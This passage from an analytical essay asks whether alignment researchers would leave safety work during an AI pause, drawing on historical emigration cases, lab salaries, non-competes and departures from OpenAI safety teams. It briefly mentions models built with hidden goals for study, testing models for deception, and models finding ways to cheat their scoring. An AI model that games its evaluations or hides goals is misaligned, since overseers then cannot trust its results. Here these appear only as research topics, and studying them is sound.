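Ties also had a larger effect in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences and medicine. Becker and colleagues think this is because a stranger can judge a chemist's work from a list of publications more easily than a historian's, so the historian needs someone to vouch for it. Alignment researchers whose best work is unpublished and inside a frontier lab may be in a similar position, because an employer who cannot read the work will rely on a former teammate's opinion of it.

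If that is right, the first few people to leave a safety team in a pause could influence where the next twenty go, whether to a nonprofit, a software company or a lab abroad. Ganguli and Waldinger note that emigration reinforces itself in this way. They also note that relatively few scientists returned after earlier wars and conflicts, so researchers who leave safety teams may be hard to get back.

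### American stem cell research after 2001

Most AI pauses would leave a large part of the field legal, as American policy on stem cells did. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, because deriving a new line usually destroys an embryo. Scientists could still use federal money to study adult stem cells or the approved lines, or they could look for private funding. Bush had promised more than sixty approved lines, but only 21 were available five years later.

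State laws on stem cell research differed. California's voters approved about $3 billion for it in November 2004, though lawsuits then held up most of the money. Louisiana, South Dakota and some other states barred scientists from deriving new stem cell lines. An American stem cell scientist who objected to the local rules could therefore move to a more permissive state without emigrating.

*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006) reports a survey answered by 365 stem cell scientists and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among laboratory heads, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

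Levine also asked about job offers over the previous year. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have received one, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to extracts in the California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 34 per cent of the offers to stem cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11 per cent of the offers to other biomedical researchers.

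A reader of the California blog objected that people in fashionable fields always get more job offers. The objection seems fair, because stem cells were new and exciting in 2005, and universities would have competed for the people who understood them under any president. Levine partly answered it by comparing stem cell scientists with one another. Those in restrictive states rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after he allowed for age, tenure and whatever made such states less attractive to all biomedical scientists. So the law probably had some effect on people's plans.

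Asked which of eight considerations would matter most in a possible move, however, 37 per cent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15 per cent chose state funding for stem cell research. Among junior researchers, 35 per cent chose the availability of tenure. The laboratory heads' preference for collaborators fits the German evidence on colleagues, although Levine was asking about moves in much happier circumstances.

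Fewer scientists moved than these answers might suggest. Publication records from 1998 to 2008 show that major changes in law had a small but noticeable effect on where human embryonic stem cell researchers went. Those who moved tended to choose supportive states. Levine (2012), in *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, likewise found that permissive policies strongly predicted which states scientists preferred, at least early in the field's development. Policy also partly explained their preferences about foreign countries. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, a study of China's and Singapore's appeal, found that among American scientists, China attracted mainly members of the Chinese diaspora.

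The restriction reduced American research output on human embryonic stem cells, by 35 to 40 per cent according to one estimate. But the effect weakened in later years, and Furman, Murray and Stern found no long-term decline in American scientists' papers in elite journals or in their papers with foreign collaborators. Many scientists seem to have continued their research without moving, by finding new funding or partners or by using different cells.

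The stem cell case is probably the closest historical parallel to a pause that restricts some AI research and leaves the rest alone. It suggests that alignment researchers would mostly stay and adjust their projects if the legal part of the field was still interesting and funded. But California's money let stem cell scientists do some of the restricted work without leaving the country, whereas a national ban on an AI experiment would apply in every state.

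Some people also left before any rule took effect. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, decided to move to Britain before Bush announced his stem cell policy, citing political uncertainty. A government that debated an AI pause for two years could lose researchers in the same way, even if it never adopted one.

### American research cuts in 2025 and 2026

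The second Trump administration began disrupting federal research funding in 2025, and foreign universities responded with programmes to recruit American scientists. This case is the most recent and the least settled. Most of the evidence is individual stories and statements of intention, but there is one good measurement.

The American Institute of Physics records where new physics PhDs from American universities are living in the winter after they graduate. Between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 academic years, the share who had left the country rose from 16 to 29 per cent among foreign citizens (Mulvey 2026, *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*) and from 9 to about 12 per cent among American citizens (Zhang 2026, *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*). For comparison, about a tenth of everyone who earned a science or engineering doctorate in the United States in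 past decades left within five years.

These people did leave, but they had to find a new job anyway. A new PhD has no post to give up and often no house to sell, so moving is as easy as it will ever be. We can't tell from the figures how many established physicists left. We also can't separate the effect of funding from that of immigration rules, because the government changed its science funding and visa policies at about the same time. The much larger rise among foreign citizens suggests that visas mattered, though foreigners may also have had better contacts and more job offers abroad.

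More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs in 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. That count includes people who retired or joined a company as well as those who emigrated, so it is not evidence of a brain drain.

The Associated Press' *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many scientists have left the United States, but its reporter interviewed some who have. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist in California, was already worried about school safety, and moved to Finland after watching colleagues lose grants or wait for them. Christine Stawitz left a federal agency that no longer matched her values, after a request to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites. She became a research software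 engineer in England. Her move combined conscience, portable skills and a change of country, which a single column in a dataset would not capture.

Polls of intention show a larger change. In one survey cited by the Associated Press, the share of young biomedical scientists who said they would stay in the United States was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who remembered intending to stay six months earlier. Respondents may misremember what they intended, especially when the news is bad, and many who now doubt they will stay won't leave.

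Estimates of how many scientists left Ukraine during the war vary with the method. A survey of Ukrainian scientists in early 2023 put emigration at 18.9 per cent, while the science ministry's estimate was about 10 per cent. Ganguli and Waldinger looked at the recent papers of 535 leading Ukrainian scientists and found foreign affiliations for 5.4 per cent. Emigrants may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the publication method misses people who have moved but not yet published, or who still give their Ukrainian university as their address. Counts of alignment researchers after a pause will have the same problem, particularly since many of them publish little.

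### The cases and today's alignment researchers

The table compares these groups with alignment researchers and three others: engineers who lost work as the Apollo moon programme wound down; physicists from the Superconducting Super Collider, a Texas accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993; and British AI researchers whose funding shrank after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. The entries are rough judgements, and those for the last three groups are based on general history, not on data that tracked individuals.

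| Group | Possible employers | Pay outside against inside | Fit of skills | Openness of borders | Funding to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists, 1990s | Western universities for the most productive; private firms, especially in Moscow | Much higher abroad, often higher in Moscow firms | Good in basic science, poor between weapons work and commerce | Newly open, but travel cost a lot on local pay | Very little from the state; small Western grants |
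| Academics dismissed in Nazi Germany | Universities abroad, mostly American and British | No university pay at home after dismissal | Usually good, though language could be a barrier | Exit legal until 1941 but heavily taxed | None |
| US stem cell scientists after 2001 | Labs in supportive states and abroad; unrestricted work at home | Probably similar | Very good | Open | Federal money for approved lines; state and private money for others |
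| US scientists, 2025–26 | Foreign universities that recruit them; companies | Varies by field and country | Good | Open for leaving; harder for foreigners to stay | Reduced and unpredictable |
| Apollo engineers, around 1970 | A few aerospace contractors, many shrinking at once | Often lower outside aerospace | Good for general engineers, poor for specialists | Open, with few similar jobs abroad | Shrinking |
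| Super Collider physicists, 1993 | A few accelerator labs; finance and software firms | Higher in finance and software | Good in programming and statistics | Open, notably to CERN in Europe | None for the project after closure |
| British AI researchers after 1973 | A few universities; American labs | Higher in the United States | Good in computing | Mostly open | Small until the 1980s |
| Alignment researchers today | A few frontier labs and some 70 safety organisations; many ordinary AI employers | Probably higher than at many nonprofits, lower than at frontier labs | Good in programming and machine learning, poor for study of new frontier models | Mostly open, subject to visas | Depends on lab revenue, donors and governments |

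The evidence is strongest for funding to stay. In Ganguli's comparison, which comes close to an experiment, funding kept people in science when their alternatives were poor but did little when their alternatives were good. The evidence for ties is next strongest. In Germany, ties modestly raised scientists' chance of emigrating and clearly affected where they went. The evidence that legal restrictions drive scientists away is weaker, because far more stem cell scientists said they wanted to move than can be shown to have moved because of the law.

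Age and career stage also seem to matter in almost every case. Emigrants from Russia were younger than the scientists who stayed, older Russians were less willing to work for a hostile state, and American laboratory heads who had tenure or were over 55 were less likely to plan a move. *The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017), which used data on 10,051 people, found that in ordinary times, too, scientists are less likely to move while their children are adolescents, especially if they are mothers. Few alignment researchers have tenure, so in that respect they should move more readily than most of the scientists in the table.

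Other influences overlap too much to separate. Moscow had higher wages outside science, more funders, higher living costs and easier access to visas, and Ganguli's comparison cannot show which of these weakened the effect of the grants. Productive scientists also tend to have more money, contacts and offers. Azoulay and colleagues found that life scientists with more funding from the National Institutes of Health were more likely to move, but that recent funding made a move less likely. A grant makes a scientist more attractive to other employers but also gives them a reason to stay, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded scientists can show either group moving more.

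The stem cell figures combine the effects of the law, a fashionable new field and a workforce with more immigrants. In Levine's survey, 35 per cent of the stem cell laboratory heads came from abroad, against 20 per cent in the comparison group, and people who have already moved country may find it easier to do so again. In Germany, persecution outweighed every other factor, and no statistical method can show what the same academics would have done after an ordinary dismissal.

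These data show little about how conscience affected scientists' choices. Ball reported that Russian scientists felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, but nobody has measured how much pay scientists gave up because of it. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because many alignment researchers chose their field out of concern about the risks of AI.

In all four main cases, scientists who wanted to continue their work could also look to places outside the reach of whatever had displaced them. Russians had Western universities, German academics had Britain and the United States, stem cell scientists had California, and American scientists today have foreign universities that are recruiting them. A pause that many countries joined would leave no such place to study new frontier models, so the emigration rates in these cases are probably higher than the rate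 to expect in a pause.

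## Whether pay and portable skills would draw researchers out of safety work

Like Moscow's scientists in the 1990s, alignment researchers have better-paid work available nearby, some of it in the same building. If a pause made their current jobs duller, they might move to other work for the money. The strength of that temptation would depend on which of today's offers remained once the pause began.

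### What the jobs pay

California requires employers to publish salary ranges, so job advertisements give a fair picture of what the labs pay before equity. In November 2026, OpenAI advertised a *Researcher, Alignment* post at $295,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post, which was open in January, offered $315,000 to $340,000, or £250,000 to £270,000 in London.

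Capabilities researchers earn more, but the difference in salary can be small. Anthropic's listing for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, also from January, gives a range of $340,000 to $425,000. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) The midpoint is $55,000, or about 17 per cent, above that of the alignment post. By June, the range for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* was $350,000 to $850,000, though a range that wide must cover several levels of seniority.

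The pay gap between the labs and other employers is much wider. The table gives round estimates for the other employers because their pay varies a lot and many of them publish little about it.

| Employer and work | Yearly salary, 2025–26 | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, alignment | $295,000–500,000 | Equity, often worth more than the salary |
| Frontier lab, pre-training | $340,000–850,000 | Equity, often worth more than the salary |
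| American safety nonprofit | About $100,000–300,000, and more at a few | Usually nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government | About £65,000–145,000 | Civil service pension |
| American university | About $40,000–50,000 for a doctoral student, $120,000–200,000 for a junior professor | Sometimes consulting fees |
| Large listed software company, product engineering | About $180,000–300,000 | Shares that staff can sell as soon as they receive them |
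| Quantitative trading firm | About $200,000–300,000 | Cash bonus, which can exceed the salary |

Equity accounts for most of the labs' lead in pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). An alignment researcher with the average grant and a mid-range advertised salary would get about four-fifths of their pay in stock. The accounts of OpenAI's British company show £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares for 110 staff in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That is about £2.3 million each, two-thirds of it in shares, and roughly double the previous year's average.

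Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the prospectus that the average Anthropic employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $1.3 million a year. But such averages are a poor guide to what a typical alignment researcher earns, because a few enormous packages can raise them. If one person in a company of 1,000 gets $300 million over four years, the average rises by $75,000 a year even though nobody else's pay changes.

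TechSpot reported that Meta offered senior researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases as much as $1 billion. The details of such offers are often disputed. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making huge offers in 2025, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. These offers go mostly to people known for making models more capable, like Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini, and John Jumper of AlphaFold. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that both left Google for rival labs within a week of each other. The offers are a poor guide to an ordinary alignment researcher's outside options.

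### Skills that other employers would pay for

Alignment researchers spend much of their working day training models, running experiments on them and fixing broken code. Anthropic asks for solid engineering experience in its advertisements for both an alignment post and a pre-training post. In both, it says that experience with language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many computers) strengthens an application. For the alignment post, it asks for only "some familiarity" with safety research.

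Some jobs already combine safety and capabilities work. Staff hired through Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) are paid $350,000 to $500,000 to work on capabilities, alignment and safety together. They work on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable product. This combination fits Belrose's view that safety and capabilities work are hard to separate.

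Evaluation skills carry over to commercial work better than one might expect. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026) advertises pay of up to $850,000 on a team that builds tests and training environments for office work, such as searching and analysing documents. Someone who has tested models for deception knows how to write realistic tasks, score thousands of answers automatically and notice when a model has found a way to cheat the scoring, all of which a company selling an AI accountant needs.

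The wider job market has much less use for safety researchers' specialised knowledge than for their portable skills. Alignment researchers at Anthropic build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can study how it arises. They also work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Few customers outside the labs, governments and a handful of auditors would pay for expertise in either. Alignment theorists, who do mathematical or philosophical work on how advanced systems might behave, are in a harder position still. A good one may find a university post or become a trader, but would be hired for general mathematical ability and would have to start again in a new subject.

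Job advertisements are weak evidence about skills because employers hire people who lack some of what they list, and the advertisements go out of date quickly. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. If models write the code, experience of writing it becomes less scarce, and a researcher's value depends more on choosing good experiments and judging what the results mean. OpenAI stresses these skills in its advertisement for people who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment and "decide what the evidence supports". Drug companies and trading firms also want people who can do this.

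However, a new employer would not get all of a lab researcher's productivity, because some of it comes from the lab's AI tools. Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and that the median OpenAI researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. The loss in productivity would shrink in a long pause, as public models caught up with the ones inside the labs.

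Most empirical alignment researchers therefore have portable skills that give them a real choice of employers, but theorists and specialists in deception have a much narrower choice. Engineers can also move into safety work, since a pre-training engineer already has most of what Anthropic asks of an alignment researcher.

### Offers that depend on the race

Many of today's offers probably wouldn't survive a pause, though the main argument that researchers would scatter assumes they would. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that a lab bases its bid on how much it would lose if a rival hired the person instead. The commentary calls the result a bottleneck premium, which belongs to whichever position is currently holding up progress and disappears when the race ends or the bottleneck moves, even if the person's ability is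 unchanged.

High computing costs also raise researchers' pay. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, so a researcher who finds a way to avoid one failed run may save the company several times their salary. This would be true even if no rival were trying to hire the researcher, but only while the company does large training runs.

Quartz also points out that the labs would all save money if they capped pay together, but that none can safely do so alone while the others are bidding. OpenAI paid one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions, after Meta had hired away more than 20 of its staff. A joint pause could have much the same effect as a cap, since a lab that isn't racing loses less when a competitor hires one of its researchers.

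How much of the bidding would survive depends on the kind of pause:

- If one company paused, its rivals would keep bidding, so money would pull people strongly, but mostly towards other frontier labs. A rival might want an alignment researcher for its own safety team or for post-training.
- If one country paused, the bidding between its labs would mostly stop. Its software companies, banks and trading firms would still hire, and so might labs abroad, some of which pay very well (ordinary model researchers at large Chinese firms earn 2 million to 3 million yuan a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*).
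- If many countries limited training but not research, labs would still bid for good experimenters. Alignment researchers with strong engineering skills would face more temptation to move into capabilities research than into another industry.
- If many countries also restricted research, the premium would largely vanish. The labs' remaining business and ordinary AI employers would still need engineers, but at ordinary pay.

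In the last case, displaced capabilities researchers would compete for the ordinary jobs as well. At the upper end of Scher's informal guess, about 4,950 technical staff would need other work, equal to 1.5 per cent of the AI jobs that American employers advertised in 2025. The wider market could probably absorb them, though few of those jobs would pay nearly as much as a frontier lab.

The job offers most likely to survive a broad pause are those that have little to do with frontier AI. Trading firms pay machine learning researchers to predict prices better, and banks and hospital systems pay them to build working software. These employers would not gain or lose much if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training larger models. But the wages they offer could still fall if a pause lowered share prices across the technology industry.

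High turnover today doesn't prove that researchers follow the money. 宁明亮Seerning cites figures showing that Meta gained 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, and that the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years. But Anthropic's research staff had also grown by about 150 per cent, so at least 60 per cent of them were newcomers, and the median would be under a year even if nobody had left. The Meta figures are better evidence that researchers are restless, though Meta is the company best known for its high pay.

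### What happens to the shares

Lab employees usually receive equity in instalments, a process called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested when they leave. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual American arrangement, in which a new employee gets nothing for a year and then 25 per cent of the grant at once. The rest typically follows over three more years. OpenAI had already cut the initial wait to six months, and it ended the wait in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It hoped that new staff would take more risks if they did not fear losing their job before their first shares arrived. The change also reduces the equity that employees lose if they leave early.

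A pause could sharply reduce the value of these shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring of 2026, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that this price assumes that development never stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus similarly. On that reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, it expects to fall behind its rivals if this plan fails, and it is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A pause by Anthropic alone would therefore reduce the value of its shares more than a joint pause, in which its competitors would stop too.

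Unvested shares keep vesting in a pause as long as the holder stays employed. If the share price halves, so does the amount a researcher gives up by leaving. Stock options can lose more of their value. An option to buy a share for $60 is worth $40 if exercised when the share price is $100, but nothing when the price is $50. Unless the company agrees otherwise, a laid-off researcher usually forfeits unvested shares and options whatever the price, and so has no financial reason to wait.

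Salaries would probably hold up longer, because employers seldom cut them and some labs have cash reserves. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, its employees cost about $6.8 billion a year, including stock. The cash equals about nineteen years of that spending, but Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Its ability to pay researchers during a long pause would depend mainly on whether it could get out of those contracts or find a use for the computers.

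### One researcher and three jobs

An alignment researcher whose lab has paused might have three job options. The figures here are invented and round. The lab offers a new safety job working on existing models, which pays $300,000 in salary and $600,000 a year in equity, valued at its price before the pause. A large listed software company offers a job building products, which pays $250,000 plus $150,000 in shares that the researcher can sell immediately. A safety nonprofit offers $200,000.

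| Yearly pay | Equity at full value | Equity halved | Equity worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned safety post at the lab | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Product job | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Safety nonprofit | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of choosing the nonprofit over the best-paid job | $700,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

If the equity is counted at full value, the researcher would give up $700,000 a year to work at the nonprofit. Halving the equity reduces this to $400,000, which is still twice the nonprofit's salary. In California, taxes would take nearly half of the difference, but the nonprofit would still pay less.

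Pay alone would not move this researcher into the product job either, because the lab post still pays $200,000 more with the equity halved. Someone who cared only about money would switch once the equity had fallen by more than five-sixths, to less than $100,000 a year. Someone who preferred safety work to product work would stay at the lab longer. A researcher willing to give up $250,000 a year to work at the nonprofit instead of the lab, perhaps to publish freely, would move there once the equity fell below $150,000 a year.

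The example depends heavily on the lab offering a safety post. Without that offer, the researcher chooses between $400,000 for building products and $200,000 for safety work at a nonprofit or government, and the lab's shares no longer matter. The researcher stays in safety work if they value it at more than $200,000 a year over building products, so leaving becomes a serious possibility. If the nonprofit or government raised its offer to $300,000, the pay cut would fall to $100,000.

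Savings also affect how much pay matters. A researcher who has already sold $5 million of shares could withdraw 4 per cent of the proceeds each year, about $200,000, and so match the nonprofit's salary without working. The AI race has made some safety staff rich enough to ignore pay during a pause, but doctoral students and new hires with no vested shares can't ignore it.

### People who gave up the money

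Some researchers have already shown how much money they would give up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left his governance research post at OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and he kept the equity, but his refusal is still good evidence of his motives because he expected to lose it. However, someone willing to give up that much for the freedom to criticise a lab might not be willing to give up as much to join a nonprofit.

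In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their reasons varied, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a commentary on the interviews. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about how painful the transition would be for workers. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on a team that studied how to control AI more capable than people, then moved to Anthropic, which he also left. Miles Brundage, once head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an organisation, AVERI, to audit AI companies independently.

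Jacob Coxon, also among the eight, was a capabilities researcher. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his resignation statement, in which he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he plainly had not left for a better offer, since he told the magazine that he had no idea what he would do after resigning and telling people why.

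Coxon also said that Anthropic's staff, who called themselves "ants", would move quickly into lower-status work that interested them less if they thought it served the company's mission. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a lab like Anthropic could reassign people to safety projects in a pause without losing many of them.

Others left over narrower objections. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A pause in training would address neither concern. Coxon left because the labs were racing, and a pause would remove that reason. Departures like his show that some researchers will give up a great deal for their principles, but they don't show that these researchers would leave a lab that had paused.

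Researchers who explain their choices in public are also a self-selected group. Few write essays about leaving a safety team for a trading firm, or about staying. Those who do may have more savings, or more confidence of finding other work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning but kept their jobs, so people with much the same fears made opposite choices about leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent.

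The several hundred people in safety jobs outside the labs may be better evidence than the famous leavers. Most of them earn far less than a lab would pay. Some could certainly get a lab job, but nobody knows how many, and a nonprofit researcher whom the labs turned down hasn't given up a lab salary. There seems to be no good survey of how large a pay cut alignment researchers would accept. A good one would have to ask about offers they had actually declined, since people tend to overstate how much pay they would give up.

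Many alignment researchers could probably earn more in pre-training at the same company, yet they have stayed in alignment. The midpoints of pay for the two kinds of work differ by $55,000, so staying may not be much of a sacrifice. Their choice still suggests that a somewhat better salary elsewhere would not be enough to draw them out of the field.

### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause forbids someone who leaves a company to work for its competitors for a set period. California does not enforce these clauses against employees, with few exceptions, and since 2024 this has also applied to contracts signed in other states. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave for a rival immediately, as long as they take no trade secrets.

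British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable in length and scope. Google DeepMind has reportedly bound some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year. British employers also use garden leave, in which an employee stays home on full pay during the notice period. If DeepMind alone paused, some of its alignment researchers might have to wait months to join another lab, while colleagues in California could move at once. The wait would matter less if every lab paused, because there would be fewer rival jobs to take. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years, provided the employer pays compensation each month.

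A non-compete at an AI lab would rarely stop a researcher from joining a hospital or a university, though it might cover a safety nonprofit, depending on its wording. A clause that covers only competitors therefore restricts moves to other labs but lets researchers leave the field. Garden leave, by contrast, usually bars all other work until the notice period ends.

Trading firms in New York and London often impose non-competes of a year or more, usually with pay. Firms use them mainly to keep a trader's methods from competitors. An alignment researcher who spent a two-year pause working in finance could probably return to AI when the pause ended, but might find it hard to move to a better-paying fund in the meantime.

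## Where people went when AI safety teams were broken up

Since 2024 OpenAI has broken up several of its safety teams while its rivals were hiring. The people on those teams are a closer match for alignment researchers in a pause than any Soviet physicist, because they had the same skills and the same kind of employer. But there were only a few dozen of them, and their next jobs are partly unknown.

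### The teams that closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company pledged it 20 per cent of its computing power, according to The Next Web. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. By Leike's account, it had about 20 members in late 2023. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and moved the remaining members to other research teams, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026).

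More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 employees had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and that only about 16 remained by August. This group was wider than the Superalignment team, and he was estimating its size from outside the company.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on governance and policy, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A third team, Mission Alignment, had started a month earlier under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved all seven employees elsewhere. According to Tech Brew (2026), Achiam told Platformer that the team's research was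 "wrapping up". He became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, after nearly nine years. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left that month, and news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. It isn't clear that all three left for similar reasons, or that all of them wanted to go. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reports that Achiam gave no specific reason but said that people could now pursue the mission outside a frontier lab. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source described the wider run of executive departures that summer as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

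### A count of 26 people

The table lists the first job after OpenAI for 26 named people. The first column of names includes Sutskever, Leike, the eight people Goldman named who left later, and five others from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. OpenAI dismissed two of those five, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

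The 2026 column lists the three leaders and six other people. Chloé Bakalar was head of ethics. Andrea Vallone led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. David Robinson, who led transparency work, quit in October, arguing that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI fired the other three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

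| First job after OpenAI | Superalignment and related staff, late 2023 to August 2024 | AGI Readiness, from October 2024 | Safety staff who left in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another lab's safety team | Leike, Schulman, Wu | | Vallone | 4 |
| Nonprofit or government | Kokotajlo, O'Keefe | Brundage | | 3 |
| New company | Sutskever | | | 1 |
| Capabilities work | | | | 0 |
| Out of the field | Aschenbrenner | | | 1 |
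| Not traced | Bills, Burda, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Markov, Saunders, Uesato | Campbell | Achiam, Agarwal, Bakalar, Balesni, Heidecke, Korbak, Robinson, Wang | 17 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 9 | 26 |

All four people in the top row went to Anthropic. (Jeff Wu's job there is assumed to have been in safety, like his work at OpenAI.) Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, Cullen O'Keefe became research director at the Institute for Law & AI, and Brundage founded the auditing organisation AVERI. Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund.

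Eight of the nine people with a known destination stayed in AI safety, if Sutskever's company counts. All of its research is on safe superintelligence, but it also aims to build a superintelligence, so one could reasonably count his work as capabilities research.

The 17 untraced people affect the result more than that classification does. The share of the 26 who stayed in the field could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if all 17 left it, to 96 per cent, if none did. The traced cases don't narrow this range much, because founders, team leaders and public critics are the easiest people to trace, and their choices may not be typical. Press coverage of Achiam, Agarwal and Heidecke leaving doesn't include their next employers, but a search of professional profiles would probably show where many of the other untraced people went. Anthropic probably hired several of those who left in 2024.

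Looking only at first jobs also misses later moves. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, left in 2024 to focus more on safe AI, according to Fortune (2024). He went to Anthropic but left within months to join Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). Wu has since left Anthropic too.

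### The people who stayed

The table omits the many people who changed teams but stayed at OpenAI. In the two cases with a headcount, at least half of the staff stayed at first. About 16 of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted were still there in August 2024, and all seven members of Mission Alignment were still there just after their team closed.

What they did next is harder to establish. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had joined teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI said the same of Mission Alignment's members, but its spokesperson couldn't say exactly where they had gone, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. At least some safety staff moved to other work inside the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's preparations for catastrophic risks, gave up that role in 2025 to become an intern on a team building healthcare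 applications.

A move like Candela's counts as scatter even though no one resigns. The researcher keeps their shares and colleagues, so c in the rule for leaving is close to zero. During a pause, a lab with products to sell could offer many such moves, and none of them would appear in counts of departures.

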